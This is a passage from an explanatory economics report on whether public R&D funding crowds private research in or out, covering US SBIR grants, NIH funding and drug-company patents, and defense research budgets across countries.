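| Multiplier (m) | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.075 |
| Change in private research | +$30 million | −$22.5 million | +$7.5 million |

An evaluator who looked only at the totals would report 7.5 cents of extra private research per dollar, although no firm responded at that rate. If the government divided the money equally, and the additional small firms responded like the first ones, private research would rise by $45 million and m would be 0.45. Two countries with identical firms could therefore report very different multipliers because they divided the money differently. In Britain, where Ugur and Trushin found that most of the money went to firms that did not respond, even a strong effect among small firms would barely raise the average per dollar.

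## Small Business Innovation Research grants in the United States

If small firms respond more strongly to grants than large ones, a program reserved for small firms should lead them to spend more of their own money on research. The main American program of this kind is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). An early evaluation found that its awards displaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. A later evaluation found that an award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital.

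### How the program works

Congress created SBIR in 1982. Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on research by outside organizations must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for small businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Eleven agencies take part, including the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services. Together they awarded $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2022. The program's legal authority lapsed for six months until a new law in April 2026 renewed it through September 2031.

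A firm first competes for a Phase 1 award, which pays for several months of work to test whether an idea is feasible. Phase 1 winners can then apply for Phase 2, which pays for about two years of development. Awards are now limited to $305,000 in Phase 1 and $2 million in Phase 2, but they were much smaller in the years economists have studied most closely.

SBIR applicants must have fewer than 500 employees. They do not have to contribute their own money, and the government takes no equity, as Howell (2019) explains in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*. The Czech program's cost-sharing rule could produce crowding in by itself. An ordinary SBIR award has no such rule, so any crowding in must come from the award's effect on the firm.

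### Wallsten's finding of full crowding out

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, used data on 513 firms, some of which won Phase 2 awards between 1990 and 1992. To correct for selection bias, Wallsten estimated two equations together. The first uses a firm's size, age, patents and other traits, along with an instrument, to predict how many awards it won. The instrument is the total SBIR budget the firm could have competed for. Agencies have to spend their whole SBIR budget, so a bigger budget means more awards. The second estimates how the awards changed the firm.

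In a simple regression, each award was associated with about 2 percent more employees. The corrected estimate, from the two-equation model, was about 1 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Among the 81 publicly traded firms with spending data, each Phase 2 award reduced a firm's own research spending by about $530,000, according to *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten's later article on the study. A typical award was worth about $500,000, so m was about −1.

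Wallsten blamed the way agencies chose projects. Under the program's guidelines, managers were to look for technical merit and commercial potential, which private investors also look for. Official evaluators missed the problem because they surveyed only winners. They asked whether funded projects had succeeded in the market, but did not establish whether the firms would have done the projects without the grants.

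The "dollar for dollar" estimate is imprecise. Its t-statistic of 2.3 implies a standard error of about $230,000, so the 95 percent range runs from a cut of roughly $80,000 per award to one of $980,000, or from about −0.2 to −2 in terms of m. The range excludes crowding in but includes fairly mild partial crowding out. Wallsten also measured spending in a single year, 1992, whereas a Phase 2 award supports two years of work.

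The 81 firms were also unusual because they were publicly traded. Lerner (1996), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, found that only 2 percent of the winners in the program's first three rounds were publicly traded when they won their first award. A publicly traded firm can sell shares to pay for research, so it is less likely to need the grant. It is also more likely to have a research budget big enough to cut. For example, a startup that would have spent only $100,000 of its own money on research over the life of a $500,000 award cannot cut more than that, so its m cannot fall below −0.2. Wallsten's result is reasonable evidence that agencies paid for research that publicly traded winners would have done themselves, but weak evidence about the private firms that made up nearly all the early winners.

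### Lerner's comparison and the idea of certification

Lerner compared 541 firms that won Phase 2 awards in the first three rounds with 594 other firms. Of the other firms, 300 had won nothing and were similar to the winners in industry and size, and 294 had won only a Phase 1 award. Between 1985 and 1995, the Phase 2 winners added 26 employees on average and the other firms added 5.

Almost all of the difference came from zip codes where venture capitalists were also funding young companies. There, the winners added 47 employees while the comparison firms lost 5. Elsewhere, the winners added 13 and the comparison firms 10.

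Some economists have taken this pattern as evidence of a certification effect, in which an award, apart from the money, helps a firm by signaling its quality to investors. Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Government Startup Grants, Signaling, and Corporate Governance*, describe the reasoning that a signal is most useful where there are investors to respond to it. But places with many venture capitalists also tend to have specialized workers and suppliers, who could help a firm make better use of the cash.

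Lerner's test suggested that the money, more than the signal of quality, explained the winners' growth. Agencies accepted only 12 percent of Phase 1 applicants in the early years, so even a small Phase 1 award should have been a sign of quality. If the signal were enough, firms that won only Phase 1 should have grown much faster than firms that won nothing. They added 6.2 employees on average, compared with 4.2 for firms that won nothing. The test is not conclusive, though, because an agency may have turned down a Phase 1 winner for Phase 2, and investors could have taken that as a bad sign. Matching also cannot rule out that the Phase 2 winners were better firms from the start.

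### Howell's comparison of ranked applicants

In the 2000 article, Wallsten urged agencies to reveal which firms had narrowly missed an award, so that economists could compare them with the winners. Howell (2017) made this comparison in *Financing Innovation*, using confidential Department of Energy rankings from 1995 to 2013. A typical competition had about ten applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the number, as a regression discontinuity study requires.

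A Phase 1 award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent. Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, found that more than two-thirds of this effect came within two years. The share of firms with any revenue rose from 52 to 63 percent. Winners also produced almost three times as many patents as unsuccessful applicants over three years, although this estimate fell to about 1.6 times when Howell left out controls for firms' earlier records.

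Firms that were probably short of money benefited most. Grants raised the chance of getting venture capital by 13.6 percentage points for firms less than ten years old and by 4.7 points for older ones. The effect was also larger when venture capitalists were making fewer deals nationally. But a shortage of finance does not easily explain why the effect was larger in cities with more venture capital, as it was in Lerner's study.

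Venture capital data do not give a multiplier, but an invented example suggests the possible scale. If the average investment were $2 million and the firm spent half of it on research, a 9-point increase in the chance of getting venture capital would add $90,000 of private research per $150,000 award, making m 0.6. But if the investors would otherwise have paid for the same amount of research at another startup, m for the whole economy would be 0.

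Howell looked for this kind of diversion among losing applicants. Venture capitalists usually invest close to home, so any diversion should do the most harm to losers in the same metropolitan area as the winner, widening the gap between winners and losers there. That gap was 11.9 points for neighbors and 9.9 for others, which is not a statistically significant difference. Howell could not test whether investors had moved money away from firms that never applied.

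Phase 2 did much less, although it was worth $1 million. When Howell estimated both phases together, Phase 2's effect on venture capital was between zero and −4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. This is partly because many of the most successful firms did not apply. Some 37 percent of Phase 1 winners skipped Phase 2, and 19 percent of those had venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 8 or 9 percent of the firms that applied. Founders told Howell that the paperwork was not worth the trouble once they had private money. Howell notes in the NBER summary that the rules also discouraged firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors.

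### Separating the money from the signal

Howell considered three ways a Phase 1 award might attract investors. It might certify that the firm is good. The cash might reduce the amount investors need to put in. Or the firm might use the cash to build and test a prototype, which shows investors that the technology works.

Howell tested certification using the fact that investors know which firms won but never see the rankings. An award is informative only if officials can tell which firms are likely to succeed. If they can, higher-ranked firms should do better than lower-ranked ones, after allowing for who got the money. They did not, so a well-informed investor would have had no reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. Investors may have trusted the awards anyway, and Howell does not rule certification out.

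If the cash mattered only because it reduced what investors had to contribute, the much larger Phase 2 award should have had a larger effect than the Phase 1 award. Its weak effect is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because so many of the firms that investors liked had already left the program.

Howell concluded that prototyping was the most likely explanation. The rise in patents and Howell's interviews both fit this explanation. The wave-energy company Oscilla Power won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the test results had helped, but the government's approval had not. Nearly all the 30 venture capitalists Howell interviewed also thought the awards did not certify quality.

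A more direct test is to give some firms the signal without the money. The European Union did this in its SME Instrument, a program modeled on SBIR for small and medium-sized firms. Expert evaluators scored proposals out of 15, and those with at least 12 points qualified for a grant. When the budget ran out, the remaining qualified firms received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence to help them find money elsewhere.

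Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, studied 176 of these competitions, with 14,904 applications and 719 grants. Winning a grant raised the chance of later private equity investment by 7 to 12 percentage points, from an average of 4 percent. But on almost every measure, including investment, patents and private equity, firms that just qualified for the certificate did no better than firms that just missed it. The benefit of a grant was also about as large when Santoleri and colleagues compared winners only with certificate holders.

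This is strong evidence that the certificate did not help, but weaker evidence that winning a grant carries no signal. The certificate was much less selective, since about 36 percent of applicants qualified for it and only 7 percent won grants. Investors could also tell from the certificate that the firm had not won. Santoleri and colleagues acknowledge that a grant may carry a stronger signal, but they offer other evidence that the money mattered more: larger grants accounted for most of the effects, and winners' patents increased before their private equity did. They had no data on research spending, so they could not test for crowding out directly.

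Mugerman and Winter reach the opposite conclusion, arguing from 11,138 grant applications by Israeli startups between 2002 and 2020 that the official endorsement can be worth much more than the cash. Firms that applied in January, when the agency's budget was fresh, were more likely to win, so they use the month of application as an instrument. They find that grants made firms substantially more likely to eventually go public. But applying in January made a firm more likely to receive both the endorsement and the cash, so the instrument cannot by itself separate the two effects. Evidence from the European certificate is better suited to separating them, and it suggests that the money matters more.

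### Open and conventional topics at the Air Force

In most SBIR competitions, the agency asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018, alongside these conventional competitions, the Air Force began to run open ones, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared winners and losers near the cutoff in open and conventional competitions. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award. Winning an open award increased a firm's chance of raising venture capital by 12 percentage points, from an average of about 7 percent. It also increased the chance of a later military contract outside SBIR by 11 points and the chance of a patent by 9 points. Conventional awards had no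 positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they did make firms more likely to win another SBIR award.

The gap remained among 507 firms that applied to both kinds of competition, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. This suggests that it didn't arise just because open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defense contracts. In conventional competitions, winners also patented more when the topic was less narrowly defined. Apparently an award can do a lot to interest private investors if the firm also hopes to sell the product commercially, but does little if only the military wants it.

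Howell and colleagues suggest that an open award helped startups show investors that a very large customer was interested in their product. This signal is about demand, so it does not require officials to be good judges of a firm's quality. The Department of Energy does not buy the technologies that its SBIR awards support, so its awards could not have sent this signal. The evidence against certification from the department's awards may therefore not apply to agencies that are also customers.

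### Why Wallsten and Howell can both be right

| | Wallsten | Howell |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 81 publicly traded companies | Small energy firms, many of them startups |
| Award | Phase 2, about $500,000 | Phase 1, $150,000 |
| Outcome | The firm's own research spending | Whether the firm later raised venture capital |
| Comparison | Firms eligible for larger or smaller SBIR budgets | Applicants just above and below the cutoff |
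| Result | About $530,000 less per award | Increase from about 10 to 19 percent |

A publicly traded company with its own research budget can use an award to pay for a project it had already planned. A new company with an untested idea may have no research budget to cut and no investor willing to fund the first test. The same program could therefore have an m near −1 for the first company and above 0 for the second.

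A grant's effect also depends on its stage. Phase 1 pays for a test that can change investors' minds. By Phase 2, investors have often decided whether to back a firm, and the firms that still want public money are disproportionately those without private backing. Howell's results for Phase 2 are weak, which puts them closer to Wallsten's than her headline results are.

Both results could also be true because the studies measured different outcomes. A startup might use a grant for research that its founders would have paid for anyway, and still raise venture capital later because the research went well. Howell's data would show only the venture capital, while Wallsten's single year of spending data would mostly show the grant replacing the founders' money.

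Howell has since found signs of Wallsten's effect. In the NBER summary, Howell reports that Department of Energy and Air Force awards both seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many awards. Howell also reports that, in the energy data, each earlier award reduced a new award's effect on patents by about 20 percent. Wallsten's sample included many such firms, with 61 of the 513 winning more than ten awards each in three years.

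### Repeat winners and the 2026 reforms

Whether to limit repeat winners was a major issue in the debate over renewing the program. They are few but prominent. Of the 10,280 firms that have won Defense Department awards since 1983, 69 have at least 50 Phase 2 awards, according to CSIS's *Are SBIR "Mills" Truly a Problem?*

Cohen, Feldman and Stern, who took part in recent National Academies reviews of the program, defended these repeat winners in Issues in Science and Technology in summer 2026. They argue that defense work takes specialized knowledge, which firms build up over many awards. They also report that firms in the Defense Department's program attract more than four dollars of other department money for every SBIR dollar. This suggests that the military finds the firms useful, but because this money is also public, it doesn't show that the awards lead firms to spend more of their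 own money on research.

According to the reviews, winners of National Science Foundation awards are more likely than other firms to attract private capital, and Department of Energy awards appear to stimulate patenting by firms that did not receive them. But Cohen, Feldman and Stern do not report how much winners spend on their own research, which Wallsten tried to measure.

The 2026 law tells agencies to limit how many proposals a firm can submit, starting in fiscal year 2027. It also allows larger agencies to award up to $30 million to firms that have won a Phase 2 award, according to the Congressional Research Service. A firm must match this money dollar for dollar with new private capital, federal money from outside SBIR, or both. Like cost sharing in the Czech program, this matching rule adds private money only if the firm would not have raised it anyway.

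## National Institutes of Health funding and drug company patents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Unlike SBIR awards, which go to firms, most NIH money goes to universities, medical schools and other research institutions, so drug companies benefit mainly indirectly. There is good causal evidence that companies take out more patents in areas where the NIH happens to spend more. It is less certain that they also spend more of their own money on research.

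The NIH had a budget of roughly $48 billion in 2025, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). In 2008 it paid for 28 percent of American medical research, while drug, biotechnology and medical device companies paid for 59 percent. About a third of NIH funding is for clinical research, such as trials on patients, and most of the rest is for basic research.

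### How the agency divides its money

The NIH consists mainly of institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, that each cover a disease or a part of the body. Congress gives each institute its own budget, but about 180 standing panels of scientists judge the scientific merit of most applications. Each panel covers a scientific topic rather than a disease. A panel on cell signaling, for example, may review applications about cancer, diabetes and heart disease.

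Azoulay and colleagues describe the NIH's funding rules between 1980 and 2005, the period they studied. Panel members scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst) without considering budgets. The NIH then converted the scores into ranks within each panel. Each institute put the applications in its disease area into a single list, ordered by these ranks, and funded them from the top until its money ran out. About one application in five succeeded, and the average grant was $1.7 million over three to five years.

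An application on cell signaling in cancer was therefore first ranked against cell-signaling applications on any disease, then competed for funding with cancer applications from all areas of science. Azoulay and colleagues call the final ordering a "rank of ranks".

These rules made it hard for an institute to favor a fashionable topic. If the National Cancer Institute wanted to fund the 20 best cancer applications in cell signaling, it first had to fund the 19 best in every other science, which it could rarely afford. Institute directors could make exceptions but seldom did. Institutes could also invite applications on a chosen topic, but these accounted for little of the money, and Azoulay and colleagues left them out.

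Scientists could not easily look for a lenient panel either, because NIH staff assigned applications by the expertise they required. In a typical five-year period, 88 percent of grant recipients dealt with only one panel.

### How equally good areas receive different sums

Azoulay and colleagues define a research area as one disease, one scientific field and one year, such as cancer and cell signaling in 1995. They identify the disease from the institute that funded each grant and the field from the panel that scored it. Their data cover 153,076 grants in 14,085 of these areas.

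Because these areas are so narrow, the study can use detailed fixed effects. If cancer becomes a higher priority in some year, both the NIH and companies may spend more on it, so the study compares cancer areas with one another in that year. A new sequencing machine could make genetics more productive, so the study also compares genetics areas across diseases. Neither comparison helps if one combination of disease and scientific field becomes more promising. For instance, the success of the leukemia drug Gleevec may have attracted both NIH and company money to cell signaling in cancer. Azoulay and colleagues use windfalls from the funding cutoff to address this problem.

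The invented example below has two institutes, Cancer and Heart, and two panels. Each panel ranks seven applications, giving the best a score of 1.1, the next 1.2, and so on. Every application is for $2 million, and the Cancer Institute has $6 million to spend.

| Rank in panel | Cell signaling panel | Genetics panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer (funded) | Heart |
| 2 | Heart | Cancer (funded) |
| 3 | Heart | Cancer (funded) |
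| 4 | Heart | Heart |
| 5 | Cancer (not funded) | Heart |
| 6 | Cancer (not funded) | Heart |
| 7 | Heart | Cancer (not funded) |

The Cancer Institute funds the three top-ranked applications, one in cell signaling and two in genetics. Yet the cancer applications in the two sciences look equally good. Each science has three, with an average rank of 4 and an average score of 1.4.

All six are close to the cutoff. If each had an even chance of funding, each science would get 1.5 cancer grants on average, worth $3 million. Genetics actually gets $4 million, a windfall of $1 million, and cell signaling gets $2 million, a windfall of minus $1 million.

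The heart applications partly determined how the Cancer Institute divided its money between cell signaling and genetics. If the heart applications ranked second, third and fourth in cell signaling had been much weaker, cancer applications would have taken the first three places in that panel. The Cancer Institute would then have funded two of them and only one from genetics, moving money from genetics to cell signaling without any change in the cancer applications.

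Azoulay and colleagues calculate windfalls from the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. They compare areas with the same number of applications in that range and adjust for average scores and ranks. They check that a windfall does not predict funding in neighboring years, and they test whether applications near the cutoff differed in quality. Among applications that won grants, those with better ranks did not lead to significantly more articles or patents. Windfalls were also unrelated to how much funding an area received for its clearly successful applications. If areas with windfalls simply had better applications, they would have received more of this funding too.

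### Following the money to patents

Scientists name their grants in the articles they publish, and companies cite articles in their patents. Azoulay and colleagues use these references to link grants to articles and articles to patents, so they do not have to assume how long research takes to lead to a patent or which disease it will benefit. For example, they can link a patent on a heart device to a diabetes grant from ten years earlier.

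Patent citations to NIH-funded research cannot alone show whether the funding displaced company research. Suppose companies would have taken out 20 patents in some area from their own research. The NIH then pays for a study that one company was about to do, and five of the 20 patents cite the resulting article. Five more patents now cite NIH-funded work, but the total number of company patents is still 20.

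To find related patents that cite no NIH-funded work, Azoulay and colleagues start with the articles that an area's grants produced. They use the National Library of Medicine's keywords to find similar articles, regardless of funder, and then count all company patents that cite any article in this larger group. The total includes patents based entirely on company research and some by NIH-trained scientists who later joined companies. In the invented example, the total would stay at 20, showing that the NIH had not increased the number of patents.

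One patent may draw on many research areas. The study divides the credit, so a patent linked to five areas counts as a fifth of a patent for each.

### The effect of $10 million

The table gives the additional company patents for each extra $10 million of NIH funding, as estimated in three ways.

| Method | Patents citing NIH-funded work | All related patents |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting only for the year | 2.6 | 4.5 |
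| Detailed fixed effects | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Windfalls | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the estimate that an additional $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This estimate is net of any displacement, so full displacement would have made it zero. The elasticity is 0.44, meaning that 10 percent more NIH funding brings about 4.4 percent more company patents. The simplest comparison gives 4.5 patents instead of 2.7, probably in part because promising areas attract both NIH money and company research.

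The windfall estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 5.3, and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The fixed-effects estimate is much more precise, but it could still reflect changes in how promising a research area is. The case for a positive effect depends on the two estimates together, because they have different weaknesses but similar results.

Sources report different figures because the estimate changed between versions of the paper. The first version, summarized in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), reported 3.1 patents, a 2017 revision reported 2.3, and the published version reports 2.7. The margin of error for the published figure easily includes the other two.

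The method of finding related patents could also inflate the result. Researchers in an area with more money may study a wider range of topics, so more patents would resemble their work even if companies had done nothing differently. In the 2017 version, Azoulay and colleagues repeated the analysis using only keywords that were common in an area's articles over the whole period. The windfall estimates fell to between 1.1 and 2.0 patents, depending on the keywords, and became less precise. The effect remains positive, but the estimate of 2.7 patents may be somewhat high.

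Much of the benefit goes to diseases other than the one the NIH was paying to study. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that a $10 million increase in funding brings about 1.4 patents for the same disease and 2.2 for others. Some patents are counted in both groups, so the split is approximate, but roughly half or more of the patents concern other diseases. They give the example of a cancer grant for research on cell division in frog embryos, which could also help scientists who study tissue regeneration. Comparing cancer funding only with cancer patents would miss such benefits.

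Both large and small companies patent more in response to NIH funding. Firms with more than 500 employees gained about 2.0 patents per $10 million of funding and smaller firms about 0.5, although small firms' patenting rose at least as much in percentage terms. In the Czech grant program, by contrast, large firms cut their own research spending. An NIH grant to a university cannot replace a large firm's money in the same way, but the firm may still drop a project that the university is now doing.

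### Whether companies move research from other areas

If a company responds to an NIH discovery about cancer by moving scientists from its heart program, its cancer patents may rise while its total research stays the same. To check for this, Azoulay and colleagues took companies that patented in an area related to the NIH funding and counted their patents from the same year that concerned both a different disease and a different area of science.

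These other patents did not fall when NIH funding rose. By one measure they increased, and the average number of other patents per patent in the funded area did not change. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it relies on fixed effects rather than windfalls. It also leaves out any company that abandoned the funded area, since it would have no patents there to link it to the NIH money.

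The 2015 summary quotes Azoulay and colleagues as inferring that NIH funding raises companies' total research spending. That does not necessarily follow, since companies can get more patents without spending more. If companies spent $4 million on research for each of the 2.7 extra patents, they would spend $10.8 million more for $10 million of NIH money, and m would be about 1.1. But if NIH discoveries helped them avoid dead ends, and they got the 2.7 patents without spending more, m would be 0.

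### Toole's estimates of company spending

In *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Industry R&D Investment?* (2005), the economist Andrew Toole related drug companies' spending in seven medical areas to earlier NIH spending in each area. An additional dollar of NIH basic research was associated with $8.38 of company spending after eight years, and an additional dollar of clinical research with $2.35 over three years. In the published article, *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Private Investment in Research and Development* (2007), Toole also concluded that both kinds of public research stimulate company research.

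The difference in timing is plausible. A discovery about how a disease works may suggest many possible drugs, but companies need years to find and test them. A clinical result usually concerns a treatment that already exists, so companies can act on it sooner, but it may lead to fewer new projects. Toole attributes the difference to how relevant each kind of research is to companies and how much scientific and market uncertainty remains.

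A multiplier of 8.38 is extremely large, though. In 2008 companies spent about $2 on American medical research for every NIH dollar, or about $3 for every NIH dollar of basic research. At that ratio, Toole's estimate would mean that a 1 percent rise in NIH basic research increased company spending by more than 2 percent. The comparison is rough, because Toole's data come from earlier years and include American companies' research abroad. But it suggests that something besides NIH funding may have contributed to the increase in company spending.

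NIH and company spending may both have been rising for other reasons. Toole's data run from 1981 to the late 1990s. NIH spending grew by about 3 percent a year after inflation, and company spending grew faster in most of the medical areas, according to *Medical Research*. With only seven areas and less than two decades of data, an eight-year response is hard to distinguish from a long-term trend. Toole also had no equivalent of the windfalls, so new scientific opportunities may have led both the NIH and companies to spend more.

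Other readings of the American evidence give smaller figures. *Forward Together* (2009), from Britain's Office of Health Economics, used two American studies to suggest that an extra £1 of public medical research could bring in £2.20 to £5.10 of company spending. These figures are still far larger than the multipliers for grants to companies. They support crowding in, but they are not a reliable guide to its size without a better way to separate the effect of public funding from opportunities that attract both public and company money.

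In *The Impact of Public Basic Research on Industrial Innovation*, Toole (2011) later studied the number of new drugs instead of company spending. Toole estimated a return of about 43 percent on public basic research but advised caution about the exact number. The return is based on drug sales, so it measures the value of the research and does not give a multiplier.

### Early and late clinical trials

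A drug usually goes through three phases of clinical trials before approval. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group of people, phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on many more patients at much greater cost. The number of drugs entering each phase therefore gives some indication of how far companies are willing to invest.

Blume-Kohout (2012), in *Does Targeted, Disease-Specific Public Research Funding Influence Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, compared NIH grants for different diseases between 1975 and 2006 with the number of drugs entering trials for those diseases. A lasting 10 percent increase in funding for a disease led to about 4.5 percent more drugs entering phase I, after a delay of up to 12 years. For a disease with 20 new drugs entering phase I each year, that is about one more drug a year. Blume-Kohout found no evidence of an increase in the number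 of drugs in phase III trials.

So the response seems to weaken somewhere between the first tests in people and the large trials before approval. An NIH discovery can give a company a new drug to try, but does not make the drug's market larger. The company will still drop the drug if early results are poor or expected sales are too low to pay for a phase III trial. The additional drugs may also be weaker than average if companies were already pursuing the best candidates.

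The NIH pays for some late-stage trials itself, but the sums are modest. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* found $8.1 billion of NIH spending on trials of 240 drugs. Phase III trials accounted for $2.6 billion of this, or about $13 million for each drug whose phase III trials had NIH support.

Funding may still have increased the number of phase III trials, even though no increase was measurable. Fewer drugs reach phase III, which makes a small change harder to detect, and they take longer to get there. Blume-Kohout also matched funding and trials by disease, so a cancer grant that led to a phase III trial of a heart drug would not count.

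Azoulay and colleagues, who did count benefits to other diseases, found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 0.08 more patents on drugs in phase III or beyond. The number is small because few patents concern such drugs, but the percentage increase was at least as large as for patents in general. The windfall estimate is again significant only at the 10 percent level. Because one drug can have several patents, the estimate also does not measure how many more drugs reached phase III.

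Blume-Kohout's result is another reason to doubt the size of Toole's estimate. Phase III trials are the most expensive, so it is hard to see how company spending could rise by several dollars per NIH dollar if the number of these trials did not increase. Companies might have spent much more on laboratory work and early trials, or run larger late trials, but neither study establishes this.

### Why drug companies may respond unusually strongly

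Drug companies rely heavily on patents to profit from their research. When a university publishes a discovery about a disease, every company can use it, but the first to develop a suitable drug can patent the drug and keep competitors from copying it. Public knowledge makes company research cheaper or more likely to succeed without taking away much of the reward. In an industry where competitors could quickly copy the product, the same discovery might lead companies to do less research.

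Patents are also a better measure of research output in this industry than in most others, because drug companies have a strong reason to file them. But companies cite some articles for legal reasons and not because they used them, so counting the patents that cite NIH-funded articles would overstate the NIH's influence. The count would also miss NIH-funded research that leads to better medical practice without producing anything a company could patent.

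The evidence from funding windfalls comes from small, unexpected differences in funding between research areas. In 2025 the US administration proposed cutting the whole NIH budget by 40 percent for 2026, according to ITIF. A change that large would affect scientists' pay and training in every area at once, and comparisons between areas in the same year cannot measure such effects.

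## Defense research spending and company research

Military research budgets have risen and fallen sharply several times since the Second World War, and much of the money goes to companies. Industries that receive more of this money tend to raise their own research spending. In one calculation for American aerospace, the increase was about 64 cents per public dollar. It is less clear that the whole country ends up with more research, because engineers may simply move between industries and the increase may not last.

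### Why economists study military budgets

The US government spent $78.1 billion on defense research in 2016, 57 percent of all its research spending, according to Moretti and colleagues. But economists are interested in defense research mainly because wars, elections and treaties change its budget far more than the research prospects of any one industry do. American defense research spending exceeded 0.8 percent of GDP in the late 1980s, fell to 0.45 percent by 2001, and rose to about 0.6 percent within three years of the September 11 attacks. Germany kept shrinking its military after 2001, while Japan started a surveillance satellite program after North Korean missile tests in the late 1990s.

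These changes affect industries unequally, since aerospace depends heavily on defense money and textiles hardly at all. After a military buildup, economists can therefore compare aerospace firms with textile firms, and with aerospace firms in countries that had no buildup.

The history of individual technologies is less helpful. Military research contributed a great deal to jet engines, computers and GPS. But Pallante, Russo and Roventini (2020), in *Does public R&D funding crowd-in private R&D investment?*, also describe failures, such as Air Force programs for automated machine tools that drew research away from more promising designs. Research that only the military wants may also give a company little to build on, as the weak results of the Air Force's conventional small-business awards suggest.

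### A comparison of 26 industries

Moretti and colleagues studied 26 industries in 26 countries between 1987 and 2009. They count only government money for research that companies carry out, so grants to universities and the budgets of government laboratories are not included. They subtract this money from companies' total research spending to get private research. Their estimating equation is, in simplified form:

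ln(private research) = α × ln(government-funded research a year earlier) + β × ln(industry output) + controls

Since both research figures are in logarithms, α is the elasticity. The controls remove permanent differences, such as those between the French and German chemical industries, and anything that affects an industry in every country in the same year, such as a worldwide telecommunications boom. They also allow for each country's GDP and long-term trend.

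A government may still give money to an industry because it is doing unusually well or badly in that country. Moretti and colleagues therefore use predicted defense research as an instrument. They multiply each country's defense research budget by each industry's expected share of it. Most countries do not publish these shares, so Moretti and colleagues estimate them from American and French shares, giving more weight to whichever of the two has patents more like those of the country being studied. The shares come from the previous year and can change over time, so a new opportunity that attracted military money in all these countries could still affect the prediction. But leaving out either the United States or France makes little difference to the results.

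The preferred elasticity is 0.518. If government funding for an industry rises by 10 percent, companies in that industry spend about 5 percent more of their own money the next year. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.92, but it excludes crowding out. The estimate without the instrument is about 0.16, possibly because governments favor industries whose research is lagging, which would make public money look less effective than it is. The published abstract of Moretti and colleagues also gives an increase of 5 to 6 percent for a 10 percent rise in government funding.

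The instrument predicts government funding only loosely. A 10 percent rise in predicted defense research goes with a rise of only about 1 percent in government-funded company research. To find the effect of the funding, the method divides the response of private research by this ratio of about 0.1, which multiplies the response about tenfold. It also multiplies any other effect a military buildup has on private research. For example, if a 10 percent buildup led companies to increase their own research by 0.2 percent because they expected larger weapons orders, the estimated elasticity would be too high by about 0.2.

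### Converting the elasticity to dollars

Moretti and colleagues convert the estimate into dollars for the American aerospace industry. In 2002 the industry received $4,306 million of government research money, including $3,026 million for defense, and spent $5,349 million of its own on research. Without the defense money, government funding would have been 70 percent lower. They multiply 70 percent by the estimate, 0.518, and calculate that private research would have been 36 percent lower, a drop of $1,948 million, or 64 cents for each dollar of defense money removed.

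Multiplying in this way is accurate only for small changes. Applying the logarithmic equation exactly to a 70 percent cut gives a fall in private research of about 47 percent, or 82 cents per defense dollar. Both methods assume that the elasticity, which comes from much smaller changes in funding, would still hold if nearly all the defense money disappeared.

The same elasticity gives a larger multiplier where government funding is smaller relative to company spending. At the average values in the data, the August 2020 version of the study calculates that one public dollar leads to $6 of private research. The table compares this figure with the one for aerospace and with results from a separate analysis of French firms. The last row is a rough calculation from the industry's total spending.

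| | Elasticity | Company spending ÷ government funding | Multiplier (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the 26-country data | 0.518 | about 11.6 | 6 |
| American aerospace, 2002 | 0.518 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| Average in the French data | 0.119 | about 7 | 0.85 |
| French aerospace, rail and shipbuilding | 0.119 | about 2.1 | about 0.25 |

The $6 figure is a poor guide to how much company research a defense dollar stimulates. It applies to an industry that gets little public money, and it depends on the assumption that every industry responds by the same percentage. Defense money goes disproportionately to aerospace, where the multiplier is much smaller.

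Accounts of the study also differ. An earlier LSE summary reported that a 10 percent increase in defense research raised private research by 4 percent. For aerospace, it gave $1,632 million in additional private research, or 54 cents per dollar of defense research. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) reported 52 cents per dollar for defense research in general, apparently because ITIF mistook the elasticity of 0.518 for an amount of money.

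### French firms

The French data cover 12,539 firms between 1980 and 2015 and show which received public money, so Moretti and colleagues can compare each firm with itself over time. They predict a firm's funding from defense subsidies to other firms in its broader industry and the share that usually goes to its own specialty. The elasticity of 0.119 is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

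For French industries, the elasticity is 0.346. Public money for one firm may therefore encourage its competitors to do more research, for example because they learn from its results. But when Moretti and colleagues look only at defense subsidies, the industry elasticity (0.150) is smaller than the firm elasticity (0.374), which would suggest that competitors cut back. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether competitors do more research or less.

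### Expected orders for weapons

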